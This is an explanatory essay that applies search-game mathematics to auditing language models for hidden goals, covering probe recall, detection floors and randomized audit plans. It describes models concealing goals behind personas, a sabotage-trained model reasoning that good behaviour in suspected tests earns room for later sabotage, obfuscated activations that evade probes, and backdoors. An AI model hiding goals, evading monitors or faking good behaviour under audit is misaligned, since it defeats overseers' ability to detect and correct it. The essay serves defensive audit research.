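# Searching for hidden goals in a model that may hide them: search games and obfuscated representations

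## What changes when the thing sought can hide

Search theory is the mathematics of looking for something whose location is unknown. Its standard cases are sunken ships and missing aircraft, which stay where they fell. A neighbouring field, the theory of search games, adds a hider who decides where the target goes and wants the search to take as long as possible. Auditors of artificial intelligence now face a search that has features of both. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks up its behaviour in training and can come out of it with a goal it does not disclose, such as steering customers toward one company or deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities. Auditors who look for such goals and find none have to decide how strong that is as evidence that the model has none.

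### What an empty search is worth

A lost object makes the easiest start. In Bayesian search, the method behind the US Coast Guard's planning software, the searcher gives every place a probability, looks somewhere, and revises all the probabilities if the look fails. The same revision works for the question whether a model has a hidden goal at all. Let p be the prior probability that the goal exists, and let q be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the goal if it is there. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come back empty in two ways: the goal exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − q), or there is no goal, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pq, so after one empty search the probability that the goal exists is

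p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose p is 0.2. An empty search lowers the probability to about 0.024 if q is 0.9, but only to about 0.19 if q is 0.05. In both cases the auditor writes "we looked and found nothing".

An empty search multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 1 − q. At q = 0.05, about 45 empty searches in a row lower the odds as much as one at q = 0.9. This assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a miss the first time does not make a miss the second time any likelier. That assumption is reasonable for a tired lookout scanning the sea, but badly wrong if whatever defeated the first search will defeat every repeat of it.

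Something similar happened after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. The two flight recorders carried acoustic beacons, and ships listened for them for 31 days without hearing them. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the probability map that the team later made for the French investigators. They assumed that a ship passing within 1,730 metres of the wreck would have detected the beacons with probability 0.77, so they multiplied the weight of every place the ships had covered by 0.23. The 0.77 allowed for beacons breaking in the crash, and it capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. The wreck nevertheless lay inside the area the ships had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to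 a charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. If so, the detection probability q was zero, and the silence gave no information about where the wreck lay.

The main map still gave the area some probability, and a second map, which assumed that the beacons had never worked, gave the wreck's true position a high probability. In April 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that the searchers would not have found it if they had ruled out the area.

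An auditor who is unsure of q can include that doubt in the calculation. Before the crash site was known, aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days without finding debris, and Stone and colleagues put a 0.7 chance on that search having been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. Suppose p is again 0.2, and there is an even chance that a detector with a q of 0.9 has a q of only 0.05 against this particular model. An empty search then leaves a probability of about 0.12 that the model has a hidden goal, nearly five times the figure for a q of 0.9.

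The wreck was easier to search for in one respect, because it was certain to be somewhere within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Each failure to find it in one place made the other places more probable, and the search could go on until it succeeded. A model may have no hidden goal to find, so at some point somebody has to stop looking and decide whether it has one.

For language models, researchers can at least measure q on models whose goals they planted themselves. Many of their tools use activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from those numbers, such as whether the model is stating something it represents as false. The probe outputs a score, and the auditor sets the threshold that triggers an alarm. Recall, the q of the formula, is the share of true cases that trigger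 the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger it.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of measurements close to the made-up pair above. The team, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny this when asked. With free-tier customers, the model behaved as it had before. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise users and 2% of its denials to free users. At that threshold, the probe flags free-tier denials equally often whether or not the model has the goal, so an auditor who started with a probability of 0.2 that the goal was there and tested one free-tier denial would stay at 0.2. If the auditor instead tested one enterprise denial and the probe didn't flag it, that probability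 would fall to about 0.015.

Nobody had trained this model to evade the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that answers free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial is not a lie and the probe's reading is correct. Even then, the probe fails to reveal the goal, which is what the auditor wanted to find. The probability of detection depends on both the detector and the situation, so a high probability in one situation does not guarantee a high one in another.

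### Three powers of a hider

Bad luck lowered q in the Atlantic. A hider lowers it systematically, and may have up to three powers for doing so.

One way to hide is to choose a place that is hard to search. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) treats a game in which boxes differ in how long a look takes and how likely it is to succeed. The hider can't change the boxes, but has reason to favour those where looks take longer and are less likely to succeed. In a language model, the "place" is the set of situations in which the goal appears. An auditor with a free account would never see a goal that appears only for enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that if damaging behaviour depends on a certain persona, probing while that persona is inactive may reveal no risk.

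A hider may also react to the search. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) models a hider who watches the first stops on the seeker's route and can then, at a penalty, move the treasure once to a place the seeker has not yet visited. A seeker who plans for this move does better than one who is unaware of it. A language model can similarly notice that an audit may be under way and change its behaviour. In a transcript on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a model set up to sabotage the company considers that a request might be a test, and that behaving well now might earn it trust and more room for sabotage later. Against such a model the 45 weak searches are no longer independent, since each one may teach it something about the rest. An opponent who chooses after learning something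 about the detector or the search plan is usually called an adaptive adversary. It may know only that audits exist, or it may have a copy of the detector, and the difference matters a great deal.

The target can also lower its own detectability, so that a searcher who looks in the right place still misses it. When the searcher is a probe, the target does this with an obfuscated representation, meaning activations that the probe scores as harmless although the property it looks for is present. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a readout that recovers the answer a model recognises as correct even when the model gives a different one. Training a model to evade the readout brought it down to the level of questions whose answers the model does not know, so Dingeto claims validity only for models that nobody has trained in this way. This kind of evasion lowers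 q itself, and looking in more places or in a less predictable order does not raise it again.

### Where the hiding comes from

The hider in a search game is a player who wants to stay hidden. In a language model, hiding can have three different causes, one of which involves no desire to hide.

An outside attacker may alter the model or its input text. The attacker can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on rare inputs called triggers, and may be able to test it against a copy of the detector before anyone starts searching. Dingeto lists an adversary with full access to a model's internals as a known threat to any fixed probe.

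Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it repeatedly adjusts a model toward whatever scores well. If a detector's verdict counts toward the score, a model can improve its score either by no longer lying or by lying in a way the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, and the second can happen without the model ever reasoning about concealment. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an essay from FAR.AI, says that lie detectors would have to prove robust to this kind of optimisation pressure before they could be used to develop aligned models rather than just monitor them, and that research is not there yet. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers accidentally applied such pressure to the chain of thought of leading models, the written reasoning that many monitors rely on.

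Finally, a model may conceal a goal on purpose because it works out that discovery would get in the way of that goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that if models often know when they are being audited, and can strategically conceal misalignment when they know it, then auditors should not expect to catch even a coherently misaligned model. This corresponds to the q = 0.05 case, and it depends on both conditions holding. The group says auditors could in principle measure how well models can evade detection and trust the audits accordingly, which amounts to estimating q from the hider's abilities. A separate Redwood Research proposal tries to get around the problem by training a second model to imitate the suspect model and looking for evidence in the copy, in the hope that the copy inherits the misaligned drives but not the skill of fooling audits. The group offers this as an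 idea for others to test.

The source of the hiding matters because it determines what the hider can learn about the detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test against it repeatedly, and a training run may use the detector's output many thousands of times. A model that conceals on purpose may never have encountered the detector, and may have to guess from the conversation whether anyone is looking. So a probe could be worthless against an attacker who has a copy of it and still be worth running on a model that has never trained against it. However, a model that can reason about audits might respond sensibly to a kind of audit it has never seen, which blind selection in training cannot do.

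### What counts as a guarantee

The theory of search games sets a standard for what a searcher may claim against a hider. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, notes that many trace the field to Isaacs (1965), who posed the game in open space, but that Bram (1963) had already studied a hider who puts a target in one of several boxes. Gal (1979) extended the games to networks, with both stationary and moving hiders. *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* (2021) refers readers to the books by Gal (1980) and by Alpern and Gal (2003) for a comprehensive treatment.

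Suppose a hider puts a target in one of two boxes. Opening a box takes a minute, and the searcher never overlooks the target. The game is zero-sum, meaning that each minute the search takes is a loss for the searcher and an equal gain for the hider. If the searcher always starts with the left box, the hider will use the right one, and the search will take two minutes. If she tosses a coin to decide where to start, her expected time is a minute and a half wherever the target is. Choosing among plans at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, is called a mixed strategy. The hider can also choose a box by tossing a coin, and then no search plan has an expected time of less than a minute and a half. That time is the value of the game, the expected result that each player can guarantee against the other's best play.

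The searcher commits to the coin toss before the hider chooses where to hide. Her expected search time of a minute and a half holds even if the hider knows everything about the coin except how it will land. A guarantee of this kind consists of one search plan, fixed first, and a bound that holds for every hider in a stated class, including one who has read the plan and chooses last. Lidbetter gives the general version for boxes, in which a single mixed strategy keeps the expected search time as close as one likes to the value of the game, whichever box holds the target.

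Most of the evidence on finding hidden goals in models shows only that a method worked against the hiders it was tried on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a search method on AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. The study screened 13 of these models and kept the 7 that showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary control model did. The method worked on all 7. The screening rule was registered in advance and is reasonable, since a model with nothing to find can't test a search method. Still, a method that fails on one such model in three would succeed on all 7 about 6% of the time. That calculation applies only to models from the same pool. The seven successes can't be used to estimate how often the method would work on a model whose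 maker had read the paper and prepared for it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, although he still thinks the study of models' internals is worth investing in.

To turn a guarantee into a statement about a hidden goal, an auditor needs a detection floor, a lower limit on q that holds whatever the hider does. The probability of a hidden goal after an empty search falls as q rises, so a floor on q limits how high that probability can be. With p = 0.2 and a floor of 0.5, it is at most about 0.11. The box games assume such a floor rather than establish one. Each box has a detection probability that both players know and the hider cannot change, and the hider only chooses the box.

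## A hider who chooses the hardest place to search

A coin toss is enough when the boxes are alike and the searcher never overlooks the target. If some boxes are harder to search than others, a sensible hider will favour those, and the searcher has to allow for it. In Lidbetter's general version of the game, there are n boxes. Searching box j takes time t_j and, if the target is there, finds it with probability q_j. The searcher can return to a box after a miss, with the same chance of success on each look. The hider chooses a box once, at the start. The payoff is the expected time until the target is found, which the searcher tries to minimize and the hider tries to maximize. Both players know every t_j and q_j.

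A searcher who can overlook the target can never rule out a box, so a search plan in this game is an infinite list of boxes. There are uncountably many such lists, but the game still has a value because the hider has only n choices and search times can't be negative. Lidbetter cites a 2023 proof by Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook that the searcher can play optimally by choosing at random from at most n lists.

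### The searcher's best reply

Start with an easier problem, in which the searcher happens to know the probabilities p_j with which the hider picks each box. Her best plan is then to look next wherever

(current probability of box j) × q_j / t_j

is largest. This is the chance that the next look succeeds, per unit of time spent on it. After each failure she revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as the team looking for Flight 447 did.

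With two boxes, even odds, equal search times and q = 1/2 in both, if the searcher looks in the left box and finds nothing, its probability falls to 1/3 and the right box's rises to 2/3. She therefore searches the right box next. If that fails too, the odds are even again.

Always taking the best next step works here, although it is a bad way to solve many planning problems. The mth look into box j is the one that finds the target with probability p_j(1 − q_j)^(m−1) q_j, regardless of when the look happens or what the searcher does in the other boxes. Every plan that keeps returning to all the boxes therefore contains the same looks, and plans differ only in the order. If the later of two neighbouring looks has the higher probability per minute, swapping them shortens the expected search. Repeated swaps sort the looks by probability per minute, which is the rule above. Each further look into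 a box is less productive than the last, so sorting never puts a second look before the first. The statistician David Blackwell found this rule, and Black (1965) found it independently, with a graphical proof that Lidbetter reproduces.

### The hider's answer

The hider can work out the same rule. If one box has a higher ratio than the rest at the start, the searcher will go there first, which gives him a reason to use that box less. Suppose he shifts probability around until all the ratios are equal. Then p_j × q_j / t_j is the same for every box, which means that p_j is proportional to

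t_j / q_j.

Lidbetter calls this the hider's equalizing strategy. It strongly favours boxes that are slow to search and hard to see into. If every look takes a minute, the hider is 18 times as likely to choose a box with q = 0.05 as one with q = 0.9. But an optimal hider in this game uses every box with some probability. If he were sure to avoid a box, the searcher would never open it, and the hider could then stay there for as long as he liked.

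The equalizing strategy is optimal whenever all the detection probabilities are equal, even if the search times differ. In the simplest case the search times are equal too, and the value of the game takes a few lines to derive.

Let every look take one unit of time and succeed with probability q. The hider picks each of the n boxes with probability 1/n. The searcher arranges the boxes in a circle, starts at a random one and goes round and round. Each circuit passes the target once, so it succeeds with probability q. On average (1 − q)/q circuits fail before one succeeds, and each of those costs n looks. In the successful circuit the target is equally likely to turn up at the first look, the second, and so on up to the nth, which takes (n + 1)/2 looks on average. The total is

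n(1 − q)/q + (n + 1)/2 = n/q − (n − 1)/2.

This formula holds wherever the target is, because she starts at random. She also can't do better against a hider who picks each place with equal probability. After any complete circuit without success, the probabilities are back at 1/n each, and her best reply is to begin another circuit. So the formula is the value of the game.

With ten boxes and perfect detection, the search takes 5.5 looks on average. When the detection probability q is 0.5, it takes 15.5, at q = 0.1 it takes 95.5, and at q = 0.01 it takes 995.5. For small q the average is close to n/q, where n is the number of places, so doubling n lengthens the search about as much as halving q. The number of places is limited in practice, but q can be arbitrarily close to zero in the formula.

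### When detection differs between boxes

The equalizing strategy is not always optimal. Lidbetter gives a small example with two boxes, a murky one with q = 1/2 and a clear one with q = 15/16, where a look into either takes one unit of time. Four looks into the murky box all miss with probability 1/16, the same as one look into the clear box. So after four unsuccessful murky looks and one unsuccessful clear look, the odds between the boxes return to their starting value, and the searcher's best replies run in cycles of five looks.

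The equalizing strategy puts the target in the murky box with probability 15/23, or about 0.65, which makes the searcher indifferent about where to begin. If she begins each cycle with the murky box, her order is murky, clear, murky, murky, murky, and she needs an average of 2.53 looks to find a target in the murky box and 2.33 to find one in the clear box. If she begins each cycle with the clear box, the averages are 3.07 and 1.33. A target in the murky box takes longer to find on average under either order or any mix of the two.

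This can't happen when both players play optimally. An optimal hider uses every box, so every box must be equally good for him. An optimal searcher therefore takes the same expected time to find the target in any box. She also uses only best replies to his strategy. Here, no mixture of best replies to the equalizing strategy gives the same expected time for every box, so the equalizing strategy isn't optimal for the hider.

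The hider can improve on the equalizing strategy by choosing the murky box more often, with probability 15/19, or about 0.79. The searcher must then open the murky box first, and if she finds nothing, the odds return to the equalizing ones. Her optimal strategy is to follow the murky-first cycle with probability 16/19 and otherwise to add one extra murky look before it. The expected time is then about 2.49 looks for either box, whereas the equalizing strategy guarantees the hider only 2.46. The gain is only about 1%, but it shows that the optimal hider chooses hard places even more often than t_j/q_j implies.

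Clarkson and Lin offer an explanation in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*. The ratio q_j/t_j measures how likely a look is to succeed immediately, but a failed look also gives the searcher information about where the target probably isn't. A failed look in the clear box nearly rules that box out, while one in the murky box provides little information. The equalizing strategy accounts only for immediate success. It would be optimal if the hider could move after every look, because the searcher's information would immediately be out of date. A hider who stays put must also account for what the searcher learns from failed looks. In 5,000 randomly generated two-box games, the equalizing strategy was suboptimal in 3,049. In 3,001 of those, the optimal hider gave extra weight to the box where failed looks provide less information per unit of time.

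No general formula covers boxes with different detection probabilities, and Lidbetter calls the hope of finding one unrealistic. Clarkson and Lin give an algorithm that approximates the answer to any desired precision. It starts with a small set of search lists and solves the game in which the searcher may use only those. Since she has fewer options than in the real game, the result is an upper bound on the real value. The algorithm then takes the hider's best strategy in this smaller game and uses the ratio rule to find the searcher's best reply. The time this reply takes is a lower bound, because the hider can guarantee at least that much. The algorithm adds the reply to the set and repeats the process. Clarkson and Lin prove that the two bounds converge. With eight boxes, it took 73 repetitions on average to bring them within 0.1% of each other.

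Their experiments also measured how much a hider loses by using the equalizing strategy instead of computing the optimal one. They drew detection probabilities at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and let search times differ by up to a factor of five. The equalizing strategy was exactly optimal in 7% of the games with five boxes, but it was within 1.78% of optimal in 95% of the games at every size they tried. So a hider who knows roughly how hard each place is to search can do nearly as well as one who computes the optimal strategy.

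Clarkson and Lin also show that the value is at most the sum of t_j/q_j over all the boxes and at least the largest single t_j/q_j. The lower limit holds because the hider can choose the box with the largest t_j/q_j, and even a searcher who knows this will need that long on average to find him. If one box has q = 0.001, the expected search therefore takes at least 1,000 looks, however high q is for the others.

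### A fixed number of looks

Expected search time is an awkward measure for an audit, because an audit has to stop at some point and there may be no target to find. With ten boxes and q = 0.1, a searcher who stops after 100 looks, ten in each box, misses the target with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, even though the expected search time is 95.5 looks.

The value also depends on repeat looks being independent. A probe gives the same score every time it runs on the same activations, so each repeat would need a new conversation or a different detector.

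A game with a fixed budget and no repeats avoids both problems. *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations* (Gal and Casas, 2014) introduces one between a predator and its prey. The prey hides in one of n places, and the predator inspects k of them, once each. If the predator inspects the right place, j, a chase begins, and the predator catches the prey with a probability q_j that depends on the place. The payoff is the overall probability of capture. An auditor can read q_j as the chance that a look in the right place succeeds. Overlooking a target is different from letting it escape, but both have the same effect on the payoff when the searcher gets no second try.

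How high a capture probability can the searcher guarantee? Write S for the sum of 1/q_j over all n places. The hider can always go to the place with the lowest q, where she catches him with at most that probability even if she is certain to look there. He can also spread himself over all the places in proportion to 1/q_j, so that he is in place j with probability 1/(q_j S). A look there then succeeds with probability q_j × 1/(q_j S), which is 1/S whatever the place, and k looks succeed with probability k/S. The searcher therefore can't guarantee more than

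the smaller of the lowest q_j and k/S.

However, she can guarantee the smaller number, V. If she looks in place j with probability at least V/q_j, she catches a hider there with probability at least V. The required probabilities V/q_j are all at most 1, because V is no larger than the lowest q_j. They add up to V × S, which is at most k, so she has enough looks.

She still has to draw k places at random so that each comes up as often as it should. One method uses a ruler k units long. She marks off a stretch for each place, as long as that place's required probability. If the stretches don't fill the ruler, she lengthens some of them, none beyond one unit, until they do. Then she puts a pin at a random point in the first unit and further pins one unit apart along the rest of the ruler, and draws the places whose stretches contain a pin. No place is drawn twice, and each is drawn with a probability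 equal to the length of its stretch.

This agrees with the theorem as restated in *Counter-intuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budget in a search game* (Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues, 2023). That paper defines λ as 1/S and gives the value as kλ when k is below a threshold, and as the lowest capture probability otherwise. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) prints λ as S itself. That must be a slip, since the value would then equal the lowest q_j however few looks the searcher had.

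While k is below the threshold (lowest q_j) × S, the hider randomizes over all the places, and each extra look raises the guarantee. Once k passes it, he always hides in the hardest place to search, and extra looks no longer raise the guarantee.

With four places, each with q = 0.9, and a budget of two looks, S is about 4.44, so the searcher guarantees k/S = 0.45. A direct calculation gives the same result, since she inspects half the places and a look in the right one succeeds nine times in ten. Adding a fifth place with q = 0.05 raises S to about 24.4 and lowers k/S to 0.08, but the guarantee is only 0.05 because it can't exceed the lowest q. It would still be 0.05 if she inspected all five places.

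Almost all of the loss comes from how hard the new place is to search, rather than from the extra place itself. The table shows the guarantee for two looks as the difficulty of the fifth place varies.

| q of the fifth place | Chance that the hider uses it | Guaranteed capture probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

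The switch comes at q = 0.225. Below that point, any improvement in the worst place raises the guarantee by the same amount, and improving the other four places does not raise it. Clémençon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a longer game, in which prey that escapes a chase may hide again until the predator runs out of looks. In that game, the quality of the best hiding place matters more than the number of places.

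Places also differ in how long they take to inspect, and Alpern and Lee extend the game to a searcher with a limited amount of time. If any place takes longer than the whole budget, the hider can always win by going there. Otherwise, a hider who chooses each place with probability proportional to t_j/q_j, where t_j is its inspection time and q_j its capture probability, keeps the overall probability of capture down to the time budget divided by the sum of t_j/q_j. The searcher can't always reach that ceiling, because her inspections may not fill the available time exactly. In an example with a budget of 7, four places take 5, 3, 4 and 7 units to inspect and have capture probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.4. The ceiling is about 0.064, but the actual value of the game is about 0.052. Finding the searcher's best reply is a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most valuable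 load under a weight limit. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) uses this to show that a computer can efficiently approximate the optimal strategies as closely as needed.

### Average recall and the detection floor

In the example with the bad fifth place, the average detection probability over the five places is 0.73. A test report would normally give this figure for a detector, and it is the right one if the target's place is random. If a hider chooses the place, a searcher who inspects all five can count on a detection probability of only 0.05. If an auditor starts with a probability of 0.2 that a model has a hidden goal and finds nothing in any of the five places, using the average lowers that probability to about 0.06, while allowing for a hider lowers it only to about 0.19.

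The number to ask for is therefore the detection floor f, a lower bound on every q_j. If the searcher inspects k of the n places, chosen uniformly at random, she succeeds with probability at least kf/n. If she can keep looking, and each look succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, the circular search finds the target in at most n/f − (n − 1)/2 looks on average. Both results hold even if the hider knows every q_j exactly and she knows none of them. Because she treats all places alike, she does somewhat worse than she could if she knew the individual q_j.

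If f = 0.5 and there are ten places, an auditor with time to inspect only five has a guaranteed detection probability of 0.25. An empty search lowers her probability that the model has a hidden goal from 0.2 to about 0.16, compared with 0.11 if she inspected all ten. Without a floor above zero, her probability stays at 0.2, because the goal may be somewhere her detector can't see. Experiments with activation monitors are needed to determine whether language models allow a useful floor.

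### What the guarantee assumes

The searcher needs a complete list of places to search, but an auditor of a language model can list them only for one input at a time. The model processes text in pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers, so a model with 80 layers that reads 1,000 tokens computes activations at 80,000 combinations of layer and token. An auditor with access to the model can read all of them. A complete list would also have to include the situations in which a goal might appear, and nobody can write down every possible input.

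The probe on Hollinsworth and colleagues' Bird Labs model revealed the goal only when the model was answering enterprise customers. An auditor who had left those customers off her list would have had a detection probability of zero, however good her probe. In the formula, a missing place has q = 0, so the guarantee is zero.

She could shorten the list by sorting inputs into a manageable number of kinds, say by customer, language or topic, and then sampling inputs within each kind. This list is complete, but q_j now includes the chance that a sampled input activates the goal. If only one rare phrase activates it, q_j is close to zero for the kind of input that contains the phrase, even if the probe always detects an active goal.

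The games also assume that the searcher knows those probabilities. Clarkson and Lin note that real searchers estimate them from expert opinion or past data. For language models, the estimates would come from goals that researchers planted themselves, and an error about one place can ruin the whole plan. Suppose the auditor in the five-place example believes that q is 0.9 everywhere, but it is 0.05 in the fifth place. She spreads her two looks evenly, inspects each place with probability 0.4 and reports a guarantee of 0.36. A hider who knows the true value hides in the fifth place, and she catches him with probability 0.02, when she could have secured 0.05 had she known it too.

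Alpern and Lee study a two-round game in which the predator can learn about the capture probabilities as she searches. There are two hiding places, and each is equally likely to have a capture probability of 1/3 or 2/3. Neither player knows at first which probability applies to which place. If the prey escapes from a place in the first round, both players raise their probability that it is a good hiding place from 1/2 to 2/3, and both should return there with probability 9/17. The predator can make this update because she sees the prey escape, whereas an auditor whose probe finds nothing can't tell whether it missed a hidden goal or the model is honest.

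The guarantee also assumes that the hider can't change the probabilities q_j. This is reasonable for a box, since putting a target in it doesn't alter how well anyone can see into it. But activations are part of the model that is doing the hiding, and training can change how well a probe reads them. A hider with free control over q_j in even one place can reduce the guarantee to zero there, which is a bigger problem for the auditor than the hider choosing the hardest place. To keep a guarantee, she would need some reason why q_j can't fall below a certain level without destroying the goal or making it useless.

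The searcher's random choice of where to look has to stay secret until the hider has committed to a hiding place. If she can't search every place, a hider who learns her choice can hide somewhere she won't look. In an audit, keeping the choice secret means choosing the conversations, layers and detectors at random after the developer has finished training the model, and leaving that choice out of anything the model reads.

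The comparison is loosest in assuming that the target is in exactly one box, because a goal in a network may be a pattern across many layers. Lidbetter reviews a version with several targets, though only for a searcher who never overlooks one. If the hider puts two targets in ten boxes and the searcher has to find both, optimal play takes about 7.3 looks on average, compared with 5.5 for a single target. If finding either one were enough, the same random arrangement would take only about 3.7 looks, and the hider would do better to keep the two together. So spreading a goal out helps the hider if the auditor needs all the pieces to recognise it, and hurts him if one piece is enough.

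Much less is known about the case where a searcher can look in the right box and still miss the object. Lidbetter lists searching for several targets with imperfect detection among the open questions. Hellerstein and colleagues point out that nobody had an efficient method for finding two objects as quickly as possible, even when detection is perfect and the searcher knows the probability that the objects are in any given pair of boxes.

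An auditor can still detect a pattern spread across a single layer if her probe adds up evidence from all the numbers in that layer. For such a probe, the whole layer is one place. Her search is harder if each layer looks harmless on its own and only the combination amounts to a goal, because then no single layer has a meaningful detection probability. She could count combinations of layers as places instead, but ten layers form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and she would need a detection floor that held for all of them.

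## A hider who learns the search plan or moves

The box games assume that the searcher's random draw stays secret and that the hider stays put. An auditor may not be able to count on either. If she can't search every place, a leaked draw lowers her guaranteed chance of success to zero. Measuring the value of secrecy more finely requires a game in which the searcher succeeds even if her draw leaks, so that a leak only delays her. Search on a line is the standard example.

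### A hider who knows the plan

A searcher starts at zero on an endless straight road. The target is at least one unit away, but she doesn't know in which direction or how far, and she can't see it until she reaches it. In *Searching in an Unknown Environment*, Kao, Reif and Tate describe the searcher as a short-sighted cow looking for her field, and computer scientists call this the cow-path problem. *Yet more on the linear search problem* (Beck and Newman, 1970) treats the problem as a game because no assumption about the target's likely position is clearly better than the others.

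The payoff is the distance the searcher walks divided by the target's distance from the start, or how many times further she walks than someone who knew where to go. Without this division, the hider could make the payoff as large as he liked by going far away. Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024) note in *Search Games with Predictions* that the game would then have no value.

She has to try one side, come back, try the other side, and go further each time. Suppose she doubles the length of each trip: 1 to the right, 2 to the left, 4 to the right and so on. The worst place for the target is just past a point where she turned round. If she turned at 2^k, she walks home, goes 2^(k+1) out on the other side and back, and only then reaches the target. Her completed trips, out and back, come to

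2(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k+1)) = 8 × 2^k − 2,

and the last leg adds 2^k. The total is 9 × 2^k − 2, so the factor gets as close to 9 as the hider likes if he goes far enough out. A target just past 4, for instance, costs her 34 units of walking, or 8.5 times its distance.

No other fixed plan guarantees less than 9, and the proof is short. Let x_k be the length of the kth trip and S_k the total length of the first k trips. A target just past x_k costs 2S_(k+1) + x_k, so a plan that guarantees a factor of 1 + 2c needs S_(k+1) to be at most c × x_k. Write g_k for the growth of the total, S_(k+1)/S_k. Since x_k is S_k − S_(k−1), dividing by S_k turns the condition into

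g_k ≤ c(1 − 1/g_(k−1)).

If c is below 4, the right-hand side is smaller than g_(k−1) by at least 2√c − c, because g + c/g is never less than 2√c. The growth therefore shrinks by at least this fixed amount with every trip and eventually drops below 1, which is impossible because a total of distances can't go down. A plan meant to guarantee a factor of 8.8 fails by the 19th trip at the latest. At c = 4 the growth can settle at 2, as it does in the doubling plan.

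In *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, Ma and Yin (2026) credit the optimal factor to Baeza-Yates, Culberson and Rawlins. However, Kao and colleagues point out that Gal had already obtained many of these results in his work on search games.

### What a secret draw is worth

The searcher can do much better by randomizing. In the plan that Kao and colleagues analyse, before setting out she tosses a coin to decide which side to try first and draws a random number u between 0 and 1. Her first trip has length a^u, where a is the growth factor, and each later trip is a times as long as the one before. The hider knows the method and a, but not u or the result of the coin toss.

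Let the target be at distance d, and let y be the length of the last trip that is too short to reach it. Because u is random, y is spread evenly between d/a and d on a logarithmic scale, and its average is d(a − 1)/(a ln a). The next trip, of length ay, is long enough, and the coin toss makes it equally likely to go to either side.

If that trip goes to the target's side, her completed trips have a total length of y + y/a + y/a² + …, which is at most ya/(a − 1). If it goes to the wrong side she has to complete it as well, and the total becomes ya²/(a − 1). She walks each completed trip twice, out and back, and then the last leg d. Averaged over the two sides, that comes to

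d + y × a(1 + a)/(a − 1).

Putting in the average of y and dividing by d leaves an expected factor of

1 + (1 + a)/ln a.

The factor is smallest at a ≈ 3.591, where a ln a = 1 + a. Its value there is 1 + a, or about 4.591.

The improvement from 9 comes in three steps. First, the searcher still doubles her trips but tosses a coin to choose the first side. The hider still goes just past a turning distance, but he no longer knows on which side she turned there, so the factor is 9 half the time and 5 the other half, or 7 on average. Second, she also randomizes the starting length, which hides the turning distances and lowers the factor to 5.33. Third, she gets the rest of the improvement by lengthening her trips faster than doubling, because she needs less protection against a hider who doesn't know exactly where she turns.

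The hider can keep the searcher's expected factor from falling noticeably below 4.591 by spreading his probability evenly over scales. He is then as likely to be between 10 and 100 units away as between 100 and 1,000, on either side, up to some enormous limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend Gal's analysis of this hider. The searcher's expected factor against him depends on the ratio of each trip to the one before, and for a given number of trips the sum of those ratios is lowest when they are all equal. Her best reply is therefore to lengthen her trips by a constant factor a, which gives the same expected factor as before, 1 + (1 + a)/ln a.

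Adding roads doesn't make secrecy more valuable. With three roads meeting at the start, the best fixed plan guarantees a factor of 14.5 and the best random plan about 7.73. For a large number w of roads, the factors are roughly 5.44w and 3.09w. Secrecy therefore reduces the factor by somewhat less than half in these searches. The optimality of the random plan for more than two roads rested on a 1998 claim that the searcher loses nothing by visiting the roads in a fixed rotation. Ma and Yin published a detailed proof of that claim only in 2026, working from handwritten notes from the 1990s.

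### When the draw leaks

A hider who sees the coin toss and u before he hides is facing a fixed plan, and every fixed plan has a worst-case factor of at least 9. For a general growth factor a, the sum that gave 9 for doubling gives 1 + 2a²/(a − 1). This is 10.95 for a = 3.591, so a searcher whose plan leaks would have been better off doubling.

She can choose a compromise. Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems*, proved that the plans in the table are the best available. If a random plan keeps its unluckiest draw within the limit in the middle column, its expected factor can't be lower than the one in the right column.

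| Growth factor | Factor if the draw leaks | Factor if the draw stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 5.33 |
| 2.5 | 9.33 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 4.64 |
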